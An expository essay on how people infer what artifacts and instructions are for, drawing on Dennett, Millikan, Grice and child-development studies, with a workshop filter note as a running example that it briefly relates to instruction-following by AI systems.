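# Inferring What Things Are For: Artifact Function and Designer Intent as a Model for Understanding Instructions

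## What does it mean to ask what something is for?

The function of a made object is the job that somebody made it to do. A kettle is for boiling water and a stop sign is for stopping traffic, and most people know both without thinking about the designers. With an unfamiliar object, a person has to infer from its shape what its maker wanted. Philosophers, psychologists and archaeologists have studied how people do this. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because a person writes an instruction to a computer for a purpose, and the wording seldom covers everything that person wanted. A system that could infer the purpose of an instruction, as people do with an unfamiliar tool, might still do the right thing in situations the wording doesn't cover.

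Philosophers' standard definition of an *artifact* is an object that somebody made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* traces this definition back to Aristotle. Wood shavings do not count, because the carver did not set out to produce them. A stick that someone throws for a dog does not count either, because nobody modified it. Some cases are unclear, such as a seashell that someone washes to use as a paperweight. Artifacts need not be solid, so software, languages and musical performances are all candidates. The person who makes an object is its *maker*, and the person who writes an instruction is its *author*. The *purpose* of an object or instruction is the result that its maker or author wanted it to bring about.

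### Function, use and affordance

Potteries make dinner plates to hold food, so holding food is the plate's *design function*, what its maker made it to do. Someone may keep the same plate under a potted plant for years, or use it in a stack to press the water out of tofu. These examples come from the philosopher Beth Preston, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They show that a thing's current *use* can easily differ from its design function.

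The difference shows when something goes wrong. A plate that splits in two under an ordinary dinner has malfunctioned. A plate too shallow to catch the water from a plant pot has not, since nobody made it for that. (What fixes a design function in the first place, whether the maker's intention, the history of that kind of object or the people now using it, is a matter of dispute.)

An *affordance* is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent, whether or not anyone intended it. The psychologist James Gibson, who made up the noun, meant it to describe the object and the agent together (*The Theory of Affordances*, 1979). A surface at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Affordances do not depend on anyone's current needs. A postbox lets a person post letters even on a day when they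 have none to post. Gibson added that this holds only where there is a postal system, so some affordances depend on arrangements that people have made.

A plate affords many uses, including carrying food, covering a bowl, digging in sand and being thrown. The list has no natural end, and it doesn't show which use the maker had in mind. Gibson made a similar point about a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob, with no use ruling out the others. Nobody made the stone, so there is no further question of which use it is *for*. That question does arise for the plate, because someone made it, and answering it takes some knowledge of people as well as of plates.

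### Three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. He called them stances because the choice among them is practical and depends on which one gives good predictions for a reasonable amount of work.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. This method covers breakdowns and freak conditions as well as normal operation, and it is the only way to predict what an alarm clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium. For complicated objects, however, it takes too much work to be practical. Dennett (1971) concluded in *Intentional Systems* that one could in principle trace the energy through a chess computer from the opponent's typed move to the printed reply, but that doing so would be pointless.

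From the *design stance*, the predictor ignores the materials, assumes that somebody or something designed the object to do a job, and predicts that it will do that job. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails when the clock is broken, or when conditions fall outside those the design allows for, as with the helium.

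Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This adds little to predictions about an alarm clock. But an opponent facing a chess computer whose program is too complex to follow may do best to find the best move and expect the machine to play it. The prediction fails when the machine is less rational than assumed, as when a flaw in its program causes a blunder, or when the predictor is wrong about its goals or information. Dennett noted that one person can switch between all three stances with the same machine, taking the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

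The design stance is ambiguous. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, observe that a person can assume only that an object has parts with functions, or can also assume that a designer with goals and beliefs gave it those functions. They call the first assumption the teleological design stance and the second the intentional designer stance, and they argue that people use both. Someone can use an alarm clock to wake at seven without thinking about the clockmaker, but working out what an unfamiliar tool is for often requires taking the intentional stance toward its maker, who may be long dead.

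### Instructions as artifacts

Dennett (1990) argued in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that interpreting a text and interpreting a tool are the same exercise: "Texts are artifacts, after all." One of his examples is a computer manual which states that a red light means the battery is running down. A reader who cannot tell whether this indicates a fault or ordinary use calls the help line to ask what the sentence was meant to convey.

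People write instructions to get something done, but a reader may not be able to tell what from the words alone. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman quotes a case from the philosopher John Searle. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes, and the two lists end up identical. If both lists have "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing the word, because his list is a record of what the man took. The husband can't fix his mistake that way, because his list is an instruction about what to buy.

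Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, and she borrowed the idea of the "irremediable incompleteness of instructions" from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. An instruction describes objects and actions in general terms, and whoever follows it has to match those terms to particular levers and trays, usually without noticing. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. People who write instructions likewise rely on readers to look at what is in front of them.

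An author cannot close every gap in an instruction by writing more. Suchman (1983) called removing the incompleteness of office procedures "an endless task". If an author adds "with the brush" to "clean the filter", the reader may then need to know which brush, how hard to scrub, and what to do if the brush is missing. Authors also write for the circumstances they know, and they cannot list exceptions for changes they have not thought of.

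Talking face to face eases the problem. Suchman reports a 1982 study by Burke, who compared instructors explaining how to assemble a toy water pump in person, by telephone, on tape and in writing. In person, the instructors began with minimal descriptions and watched whether the apprentice coped. When they could not interact with the apprentice, just as someone writing a note cannot interact with its reader, they tended to over-elaborate, apparently to prevent trouble they would not be there to fix.

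People often also have to say something more specific than they mean in order to say anything at all. Dennett's example is a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. Similarly, an author who wants a job to be done regularly will name a day of the week, and the day then looks like part of what the author wanted.

An *incomplete instruction* is one whose wording leaves out something its purpose requires. A *literal reading* applies the words as written, and a *purposive reading* applies them so as to serve the purpose behind them. *Intent-following* means doing what the author wanted, even where the words do not say it. Purposive reading can lead to intent-following, but it is unreliable if the reader guesses the purpose wrongly, and people guess very readily. In an experiment by Garfinkel that Suchman describes, students asked a supposed counsellor in another room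 yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and reconsidered.

### The hook and the note

A newcomer to a workshop finds a bent wire hook hanging by a machine, and a note that reads "Clean the filter every Monday". Someone wrote the note when the machine ran one shift a day, but the machine now runs two.

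The hook affords many uses, such as hanging a coat, clearing a blockage or fishing a dropped bolt out of a gap. To infer its design function, the newcomer has to ask why someone would bend this piece of wire in this way and keep it here. Since someone bent it, a straight wire presumably would not do. It hangs by the machine rather than by the door, so it is less likely to be for coats. If the filter sits at the back of a slot too narrow for a hand, and the bend fits the filter's handle, a good guess is that the hook is for pulling out the filter.

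Dennett describes the same reasoning about the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. The evidence that it was a model of the heavens is that it would have been a good one, because calculations of how its wheels turn match what the Greeks knew of the planets' motions. But a good fit can still mislead people about an object's original purpose. If the other workers now use the hook to rake out metal shavings, a newcomer who only watches them will learn its current use and may never find out why anyone made it.

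On a literal reading the note is simple. The newcomer cleans the filter on Monday and forgets about it until the next. Doing what the author wanted takes more thought. People clean filters because dirt builds up and a clogged filter does some kind of harm. Dirt probably builds up with the hours the machine runs and not with the days of the calendar. If so, "every Monday" was a convenient way of asking for a cleaning after a week's running at one shift a day, and the machine now does that much running in half the time. The purposive reading is to clean the filter about twice a week. (How confident the newcomer should be in that, and how often to clean, one can work out numerically.)

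Any step in that reasoning could be wrong. The author may have chosen Monday because an inspector comes on Tuesdays. Weekly cleaning may have left such a wide margin that two shifts are still safe, or each cleaning may wear the filter a little. The right schedule also depends on when the author wrote the note. If the author wrote it after the second shift began, "every Monday" would already allow for the extra running, and the filter would need cleaning once a week rather than twice.

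The author left out other steps too, such as switching the machine off first and putting the filter back afterwards, most likely because it didn't occur to them that anyone would need telling. The author also didn't say how to get the filter out, but the reader may be able to work that out from the hook.

An extra cleaning on Thursday does not go against the wording, so the newcomer can satisfy both readings at once. The readings would conflict if the machine stood idle for a month. A literal reader would keep cleaning a clean filter, while a purposive reader would skip the cleaning and disobey the wording. Skipping a cleaning takes more confidence in one's guess about what the author wanted than adding one does, so if the author is still in the building, it is better to ask.

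An AI system could be in the newcomer's place. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. In AI, an *agent* is a system, often built around a language model, that can take a series of actions toward a goal, such as running programs or ordering parts. (In philosophy and psychology, the word covers anything that acts, including people and animals.) Researchers compare these systems on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. Developers also train many of them with a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour with a number that training tries to increase. A reward function is also an artifact, and it can be as incomplete as a written note. One that gave a point for every Monday cleaning would leave out everything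 that was missing from the workshop's note.

A language model might correctly explain, when asked, that the note is there to keep the filter from clogging, and then clean the filter only on Mondays. Inferring a purpose and acting on it are separate abilities, which leaves two questions. Do models represent why things were made, and do models that infer purposes better also follow intent better?

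## Who decides what a tool or an instruction is for?

Suppose someone bent the workshop's hook into shape for pulling out the filter, but it works better for raking out metal shavings, and the workers have used it only for shavings for years. Philosophers disagree about what determines the hook's purpose. Some go by the maker's intention, and others by what the object does well, how people use things of that kind, or why people keep making them. A reader who wants to serve the purpose of the note beside the hook must also decide what determines that purpose.

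### The maker's intention

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that a designer or producer gives an artifact its function by intending it to do something. A car is therefore for transport, even though driving one over oranges would produce some juice. Juvshik, who gives the orange example in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, treats Baker's view as a version of *function essentialism*. Function essentialists believe that every artifact must have a function, and that one particular function makes all chairs chairs and belongs to nothing else.

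Defining a tool by its maker's intention explains how it can fail and still be that kind of tool. A can opener that has never opened a can is still a can opener, because somebody made it to open cans. But makers can fail so badly that their intentions don't determine what they have made. Someone who pushes some dirt into a pile and calls it a chair has not made a chair. Dennett imagines an inventor who sets out to build a new kind of alarm clock and ends up with something that is, at best, a new kind of paperweight. It is hard to say how close to success a maker has to come for the intention to count.

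Juvshik rejects function essentialism, partly because people sometimes make things that are not for anything. An artist may set out to make a work that serves no purpose, and Duchamp's *Fountain* may be a real example. If so, the fact that someone made a thing deliberately doesn't show that it has a purpose. Instructions are rarely like this, but "Clean the filter every Monday" might appear in a grammar book as an example of an imperative, and its author would not want anyone to clean a filter.

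### What the thing does best

Dennett denies that the maker of a thing decides what it means or is for. He begins with texts, citing the literary critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, who argued that it is a mistake, the *intentional fallacy*, to settle what a poem means by finding out what the poet intended. Dennett grants that asking the author works very well for everyday writing. Jones knows better than anyone what Jones's shopping list means, and a sign saying "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" has virtually only one reading. But the author of a poem or a philosophical dialogue may be dead, may have forgotten what they meant, or may sincerely insist on a worse interpretation than the one readers have found.

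Dennett rejects the common assumption that some fact deep in the author's mind must settle what the author meant, because anything found there would itself need interpreting. He once umpired a baseball game and jerked up his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When people asked which he had meant, he didn't know, and a brain scan that found both intentions would not have told him. He eventually went with the shout because he was a practised speaker and an unpractised signaller, which any spectator could have reasoned just as well.

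Artifacts can be treated in the same way. Scholars identified the Antikythera mechanism as a model of the heavens because it would have been a good one. Dennett finds the same kind of argument in a dispute over the *cerce*, a device medieval builders used to construct cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. A later historian, John Fitchen, answered that the extended cerce would have been too weak, and that using it as staging would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template, and backed this up by working out a better way the builders could have supported the stonework. Dennett calls this reasoning from *optimality*, in which the fact that an object would have been a bad cherry-pitter is evidence that it wasn't one.

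Dennett thinks people interpret each other by the same method. Someone who wonders why John turned down a party invitation assumes that John had a reason that seemed good to him. Biologists also interpret organisms this way. To explain why a certain bird lays four eggs, a biologist supposes that four is better than three or five, then works out what would have to be true of food and survival for that to be so. If the resulting predictions fail, the biologist looks for something the explanation left out. The method gets results even though natural selection has no thoughts to consult. Dennett concludes that interpreting texts, people, artifacts and organisms is a single activity, and that none of it depends on finding an intention in somebody's head.

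Dennett argues that "the inventor is just another user". Inventors usually know more than others about their devices, but someone else may find a better use. An old-fashioned solid iron, for example, now works much better as a bookend than as an iron. Computers would be no worse at word processing if Turing and von Neumann had objected to that use. Present users don't have final authority either, because they too can overlook what a thing is good for. Dennett accepts that there may be no single right answer to what a thing is for.

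He adds that one can often attribute functions more reliably by ignoring what the maker said. By "reliably" he means that the attribution is likely to stay useful. That is a sensible aim for someone deciding what to do with an old iron, but a historian may instead want to know why people made it.

### Bringing the maker back in

In *Optimality vs. Intent* (2008), the philosophers Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen argued that interpreters need to consider the maker's intentions. Vermaas and colleagues report that they rejected Dennett's view both as a description of how people interpret artifacts and as advice on how to do it. They challenged the description by citing psychological experiments in which the designer's intention affected people's judgements, though psychologists disagree about how much.

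*La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett* (León and Lawler, 2019) uses a case from archaeology to argue against inferring an artifact's purpose only from what it does well. Some Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper would work as electric cells, so some people have called them batteries. But the paper reports that archaeologists have rejected every electrical use proposed, because either an indispensable part was missing or chemical analysis showed that the necessary reaction had never taken place. The vessels more probably held sacred scrolls. On that account, the makers chose iron and copper because they believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror, a reason that an interpreter who considered only what the vessels can do would miss.

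Vaesen and van Amerongen also considered a DVD player. A new owner can find the play button without opening the manual because the button is green, has a triangle on it, or is labelled "play". The owner is treating the designer as a rational person who was trying to communicate. A green button doesn't play discs any better than a grey one, so its colour makes sense only as something the designer wanted people to notice.

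Vermaas and colleagues split the design stance into one version with a designer and one without, partly in response to this dispute. After a gas explosion, an engineer may say that a light switch functioned as a detonator without suggesting that anyone designed it to. The engineer assigns that function, whereas an interpreter of the Babylonian vessels has to work out what function somebody else assigned. Vermaas and colleagues suggest bringing in the designer when the function that looks best to the interpreter leads to false predictions. The interpreter should then try functions that would have looked best to someone with the designer's knowledge. For example, a European may be puzzled that an online shop asks for a state as well as a country, until they realize that the programmer had customers elsewhere in mind. The drawback is that the interpreter then has to think about the designer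 as well as the object.

León and Lawler defend Dennett by distinguishing actual designers from hypothetical ones. Some literary theorists hold that a text's meaning depends on the intentions readers can attribute to a hypothetical author, whatever the real author had in mind. León and Lawler read Dennett's view of artifacts the same way. An engineer who takes apart a rival's product assumes that an intelligent designer had reasons for each part, and this assumption can be useful even where it is false, as it is with organisms. The message on the play button can likewise come from a hypothetical designer. On the psychology, they argue that Dennett wanted to identify what works well in people's ordinary reasoning, so the fact that people also reason in other ways doesn't count against him. They admit that his view would face a serious problem if appeals to the original designer turned out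 to be central and irreplaceable.

They also point out that Dennett can take historical circumstances into account. In a later book he imagined Martians examining an electronic typewriter that contains an 8088 chip, which is a complete computer. The Martians would expect far too much of the typewriter unless they knew that installing a whole computer had been cheaper than designing a chip that did only what a typewriter needs.

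This defence makes Dennett consistent, but it also concedes a lot. The interpreter has to choose the hypothetical designer's beliefs and budget. The vessels would be batteries if the designer knew modern chemistry, but scroll cases if the designer held Babylonian beliefs about metals. To find out why people made the vessels, the interpreter has to give the designer the real makers' beliefs, which in practice differs little from asking what those makers intended. The remaining question is whether a thing can have a function that nobody knew about. León and Lawler concede that on Dennett's view the vessels might have been batteries in some sense all along, and they think it is fair to criticise him for this.

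### A history of copying

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines a thing's *proper function* by its history. One way a thing can get a proper function is by being a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and existing because they did it. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners have descendants with hearts. Can openers are for opening cans because people made more of them after the earlier ones worked.

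Alternatively, a thing may get its function from whatever produced it. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function, and her example in a later paper, *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, is the honey bee's dance. Bees have a mechanism that adjusts the dance to the position of the nectar, so each dance is for sending other bees in a particular direction, even if no bee has danced exactly that way before. She thinks human intentions work similarly. An intention is for bringing about what the person intends, and an object made to carry out an intention gets its function from that intention. A new invention can therefore have a proper function without any history of copying.

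Millikan's main argument is that a defective thing is still for what it fails to do. The philosopher Robert Cummins had analysed a thing's function as what it contributes to some larger system. By that analysis, clouds in the water cycle have the function of making rain. Millikan agrees that clouds *function as* rain-makers, but says that making rain is not what they are *for*. A can opener that won't open cans, by contrast, doesn't function as a can opener but is still for opening cans.

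Resemblance to working openers doesn't explain why a broken opener counts as an opener. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and an opener built on a completely new principle might not look like any earlier opener. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin saying that a brake he had made for a train was a very good brake but hadn't worked yet. She says it is funny that he calls it very good, but not that he calls it a brake.

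If an object's function depends on its history, an object with no history has no function. Suppose a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person came together by accident. On Millikan's definition, the double's heart would not be for pumping blood. She accepts this and compares her definition to the chemist's definition of water as H2O, which describes what underlies the cases people actually meet and does not have to fit every case they can imagine. This consequence seems acceptable, since nobody is likely to come across an accidental double.

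Her account also handles changes of use fairly well. An old iron on a bookshelf functions as a bookend but is still for ironing. If a foundry began casting new irons because the old ones had sold well as bookends, the new ones would be for holding up books.

### What an imperative is for

Millikan applies the same idea to language. People keep copying words and grammatical forms from one another because the forms are useful to both speakers and hearers. Speakers would stop using imperatives if nobody ever complied, and hearers would stop complying if they never got anything out of it, though pleasing the speaker is often enough. She concludes that a proper function of the imperative mood is to bring about the action the speaker names.

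Something can have a purpose even if it fails to achieve it most of the time. Millikan (1995), in *Pushme pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which is for protecting the eye even though it may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out.

She notes in the same paper that people copy words and constructions but not usually whole sentences. The workshop's note, "Clean the filter every Monday", may never have been written before, but its words and imperative form have functions that come from centuries of other people's speech. Together, these amount to getting the reader to clean the filter on Mondays. The note as a whole has a further function that comes from what its author wanted. These two functions roughly match the literal and purposive readings.

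The function a sentence has from the history of its language can conflict with the function the speaker intends. Millikan observes that someone who says "Open the door" may be joking or may misunderstand the words. A foreign visitor who confuses "open" with "close" says it to get the door shut, even though the sentence's function in English is to get it opened.

Critics have questioned whether compliance belongs to the function of language in this way. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* contrasts Millikan's theory with the view that understanding what someone says is separate from believing it or complying with it. A worker who reads the note and refuses to touch the filter has still understood it. Millikan does not think that convention obliges anyone to comply. Chess players can stop mid-game and play dolls with the pieces, because the rules only determine what would count as continuing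 the game. But she does think that the refusal leaves a conventional pattern unfinished, which is open to doubt. Another critic, in *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, suspects that the idea of what something is "selected for" does not carry over from biology to language. There is no record of the first imperatives to show what kept them in use, so the main support for her claim is that a better explanation is hard to think of.

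In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod uses the theory to argue that a language model's text can be meaningful even if the model has no intentions. He reasons that whether the text is meaningful depends on whether the model reproduces words because of the functions they have served among people. If he is right about writing, something similar may hold for reading. A reader could respond correctly to an imperative without thinking about the person who wrote it. That would be enough for a literal reading, but a purposive one requires some idea of what the author wanted to achieve.

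### How far an instruction resembles a tool

People usually make tools and write instructions to get things done, and the exceptions are odd. For example, a sergeant who orders a recruit to polish clean boots has a purpose unrelated to the boots.

People who make tools or write instructions also have certain conditions in mind. A desk lamp lights up when someone presses the switch, but Millikan points out that it won't under water or at a thousand degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody considers that a fault in the lamp. She argues that only a thing's history can show which conditions are normal for it. The author of the workshop's note had in mind a machine running one shift a day, so a second shift is outside the note's normal conditions, roughly as being under water is for the lamp. The comparison seems most helpful here, because it gives the reader a reason to doubt the wording without supposing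 that the author wrote it badly.

Authors can write bad instructions, just as inventors can build devices that don't work. The owner of a faulty alarm clock will find out when it doesn't ring, but a worker who follows a mistaken instruction to the letter may never notice that anything is wrong.

One difference from tools is that an instruction addresses somebody. Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), separated the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which people mean things by what they say. For the second sense he required three intentions, which *Grice on Meaning* sets out in order:

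1. The speaker intends the audience to believe something.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends the audience to form the belief because they have recognised it.

One of Grice's examples shows why he added the last condition. A man leaves broken china where his wife will see it. He wants her to know it is broken, and he may want her to realise that he wants this. But she would know it from the china anyway, so he has let her find out rather than told her.

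An instruction is meant to produce an action rather than a belief, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson proposed when he extended Grice's account to requests and orders. Someone can use the hook to pull out the filter without ever wondering who made the hook, but the note works only on readers who believe somebody wants the filter cleaned. If spilt oil formed the same words on the floor, they would give nobody a reason to clean anything.

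The contrast is not absolute, because some tools are also meant to communicate with people. The philosopher Randall Dipert, as summarised by Vermaas and colleagues, reserved the word "artifact" for objects whose makers meant others to recognise that someone had altered them for a use. The DVD player's green button fits that description, as does the shelf of Dennett's stepladder, which has "THIS IS NOT A STEP" printed on it. But a stepladder would still support a painter without its label, whereas an instruction has no effect until someone recognises it as one.

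Grice's account also shows that a purposive reading can go beyond what the writer meant, as well as beyond the words. Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*, he took the speaker's meaning to depend entirely on the speaker's intentions. If the note's author wrote "filter" but was thinking of the strainer next to it, the author meant the strainer. The author also hoped that the machine would not clog, but may not have cared whether readers recognised that hope. If so, preventing clogs was the author's purpose in writing but not part of what the author meant, and a reader who cleans on Thursdays as well is going beyond the author's meaning.

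Readers can also often ask the author what they meant, as Dennett concedes for shopping lists and manuals. The intentional fallacy is a worry about poems and ancient dialogues, which are very different from most instructions. But an author who never thought about a second shift has no past intention to report, much like Dennett after the baseball game. If the author now decides on "twice a week", that is a new instruction, but it still settles the matter as long as the author is entitled to give instructions about the machine.

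A person who gives an instruction may also have authority over the reader, which inventors don't have over the people who buy their inventions. On Strawson's account, which Millikan reports, someone giving an order intends the hearer to understand that there may be consequences for not complying, while someone making a request does not rely on that. Using a telephone as a doorstop doesn't disobey its inventor, but a worker who ignores the note because the filter looks fine may get in trouble with the manager even if the filter is fine. The authority may also belong to someone other than the writer, since, as Strawson noted, a speaker is sometimes only a mouthpiece. If a clerk copied the note out of a maintenance contract, asking the clerk what it is for won't help the reader much.

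Finally, anyone may take the hook home and hang a coat on it. A worker can use the note as a bookmark, but that changes the use of the paper, not the instruction. Nobody can decide that "Clean the filter" is now a reminder to sweep the floor, then sweep it and claim to have followed the note. A group can change an instruction's purpose over time, however. Suppose the workshop installs a filter that no longer needs cleaning by hand, but the foreman keeps replacing the faded note because the job gives apprentices practice at taking the machine apart. On Millikan's account, the new copies are for training apprentices. The change comes from whoever keeps putting the note up, not from a newcomer who reads it.

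Dennett's method therefore carries over to instructions better than his conclusion does. A newcomer can work out the note's purpose much as Fitchen worked out the cerce's, by asking what it would have been good for in the circumstances. But the note's author is not necessarily just another reader, because people who accept an instruction have usually agreed to do what somebody else wants, whereas people who use a tool owe its maker nothing.

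### Back to the filter

A newcomer who goes by the author's intention will try to find out why the author wanted the filter cleaned. The newcomer will then go by the machine's running hours if the aim was to prevent clogging, or keep to Mondays if the aim was to be ready for an inspector on Tuesday. If the author never considered a second shift, the newcomer has to work out what the author would have wanted, which means reasoning about a hypothetical author, much as León and Lawler recommend.

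Going only by what works best, the newcomer might ignore Mondays and, if the machine has a gauge that shows when the filter is clogging, clean the filter then. This would keep the filter in excellent condition, but the newcomer would not find out about the inspector, because nothing about the filter or the gauge suggests one, just as nothing about iron and copper suggests divine terror. Dennett would presumably tell the newcomer to ask, since he thinks asking works for this kind of text.

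The newcomer could instead copy the other workers. If they ignore the note and clean the filter only when the machine stalls, the newcomer will do the same. Nobody will be surprised, but this may be bad for the machine.

On Millikan's theory, the function of the note's wording is to get the filter cleaned on Mondays, and the function of the note as a whole is to achieve whatever its author wanted, which was probably a clear filter. When these functions conflict, as they do while the machine stands idle, the theory doesn't settle which one the newcomer should serve. That depends on who has authority over the machine and how much harm a mistake would do. Cleaning a clean filter wastes a few minutes, so a newcomer with nobody to ask might as well do it. If each cleaning wore the filter out a little, there would be more reason to leave it alone.

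## How do people work out what an object was made for?

Dennett thought an inventor is just another user, while Baker thought the maker decides what an object is for. Psychologists have tested which view is closer to how ordinary people think. In most of their experiments, the experimenter describes an unfamiliar object that one person made for one purpose and another person uses for a different one, then asks what the object is for.

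Adults usually judge what an object is by what its maker intended, even when its use or appearance suggests something else. Kelemen and Carey review several examples in *The Essence of Artifacts*. Adults judged that something made for exercising backs was still for that purpose when people used it every day to stretch clothes. They called an object a teapot if somebody had made it for tea, even if its user watered flowers with it. They also accepted that an object with the features of an umbrella was a lampshade because its creator had intended it to be one.

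But adults don't accept every purpose they hear about. Malt and Johnson (1992) described a rubber sphere that was manufactured and sold to carry people over water. It was hitched to a team of dolphins and had a large suction cup to hold it in place, and participants would not call it a boat. Kelemen and Carey suspect that the participants didn't believe anyone would design a boat that way when better designs exist. On their account, people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object. They infer the maker's purpose from the object's shape, as the newcomer does with the workshop's hook, and they also use the shape to check its stated purpose.

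### The maker against the user

Much of the research is on children, because psychologists want to know whether people are born with the design stance or develop it. Kelemen (1999) told adults and a group of four- and five-year-olds about invented objects. In one story, someone made an object for squeezing lemons and immediately gave it to another person, who picked up snails with it. Depending on the version, the second person did this by accident or on purpose, and once or many times. In every version, both age groups tended to say that the object was for squeezing lemons.

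Psychologists disagree about how strong the children's preference was. Kelemen and Carey report no overall difference between children and adults. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, put the preference at 61% for the four-year-olds and 86% for the adults. Guessing would produce 50%, so the four-year-olds' preference was rather weak. When Kelemen later repeated the test with real objects that children could handle, three-year-olds guessed, while five-year-olds chose the maker's function 72% of the time.

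Matan and Carey (2001) found less evidence that four-year-olds use the maker's intent to decide what an object is. In one of their stories, a character made something to eat dinner on, but before anyone had eaten from it, someone else took it to the park and threw it to other people. The children had to say whether it was a plate or a frisbee. Four-year-olds did no better than guessing in one study and only slightly better in another. Many of them had trouble remembering who had made the object and why, as if that were irrelevant. Six-year-olds remembered, chose the plate, and gave the maker's intent as their reason.

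German and Johnson (2002) found that when an object's maker and its new owner called it by different names, five-year-olds used the maker's name, but when the two had different uses for it, the children had no preference. Kelemen and Carey question the materials because more than half of the adults, too, at first chose the maker's function on no more than half of the trials.

Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, repeated the comparison with drawings of objects that adults had judged equally suitable for two different uses. In one example, Jack made an object for catching goldfish, but Sally uses it for carrying bottles. In another version, everyone uses it for carrying bottles. Some participants were asked what the object was really for, and others whether it was really a bottle carrier or a fish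 catcher. Each participant answered about four objects, so someone guessing would agree with the maker twice on average.

| Average times out of four that participants sided with the maker | "What is it for?" (one other user) | "What is it for?" (everyone uses it differently) | "What is it?" (one other user) | "What is it?" (everyone uses it differently) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
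| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Adults went by the maker throughout. Children did so only when they were choosing a category and the maker disagreed with a single other user. Defeyter and colleagues think this is because names depend on agreement. Nothing about a chair's structure requires people to call it a chair, so what other people call it is good evidence of what to call it. But an object's structure limits what it can be for, whatever people agree on.

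Children of the same age, given the same facts, therefore seem to respect or ignore the maker's purpose depending on how the experimenter words the question, so it is hard to say at what age a child "has" the design stance. Defeyter and colleagues suggest that the stance consists of several parts, which children may use in one task and not in another.

### What younger children can do

Other experimenters have found signs of the design stance in children of three and even two, though most of these results have a simpler explanation. Gelman and Bloom (2000) told children about a newspaper that ended up in the shape of a hat. From the age of three, children were more likely to call it a hat if somebody had folded it on purpose, and more likely to name the material if the shape was an accident. Jaswal (2006) showed children objects such as a key-shaped one that an adult called a spoon. Children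 thought it was meant to be used as a spoon if the adult had made it, but for opening doors if the adult had only found it.

Defeyter and colleagues object that neither Gelman and Bloom's experiment nor Jaswal's compared the maker's purpose with anyone else's. The first compared a deliberate act with an accident, and the second compared a maker with a finder. A child could give the right answers by knowing only that people who make things get to name them.

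In a study by Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008), when three- and four-year-olds asked what an unfamiliar object was, an adult showed them a function that either accounted for the object's main features or left most of them unexplained. Children who were shown the implausible function were dissatisfied and asked more questions about what the object did. Asher and Kemler Nelson concluded that children adopt the design stance earlier than most psychologists had thought. Defeyter and colleagues accept that the children knew structure and function go together, but see no evidence that they were thinking about a designer. A child may feel that a handle must do something without supposing that anyone put it there for a reason.

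Children also decide quickly what a tool is for. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, tested 16 children at each age from two to four. The experimenter turned on a light by pushing one of two tools into a slot in a box. The other tool would have worked equally well. The experimenter pointed out that the tools' ends were the same size, and the child pushed the second tool into a similar slot in its "holder". The children then had to say which tool they needed to turn on the light and which to crush a cracker, and they answered again one to three days later.

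After seeing a tool in use, two-year-olds chose it 77% of the time for the light, but only 31% of the time for the cracker. The figures for four-year-olds were 86% and 23%. Most of the children also thought their teacher, who had not been there, would need the same tools.

To rule out simple copying, Casler and Kelemen had the experimenter colour in a shape with one of two crayons, and 88% of the two-year-olds picked the other crayon for themselves. In a separate study, four- and five-year-olds usually chose the familiar tool for its job even when they had to reach across a table or open a tight lid to get it. But captive monkeys trained for a long time to pull in food with one tool show no preference for it once other workable tools are available.

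None of this requires a child to think about makers, and the experimenter never mentioned one. Casler and Kelemen say the children treated a tool as "for" one lasting purpose, which they call a precursor of the design stance. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007), in *The Role of Information About "Convention," "Design," and "Goal"*, report that 24-month-olds in a later study kept returning to the same tool for its job but also used it for other jobs. A child who infers a tool's purpose from its first user will be wrong whenever that user is doing something unusual. German and colleagues note that this shortcut is sensible because people mostly use things for what their makers intended, and children see objects in use far more often than they see anyone making them.

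### When the full design stance appears

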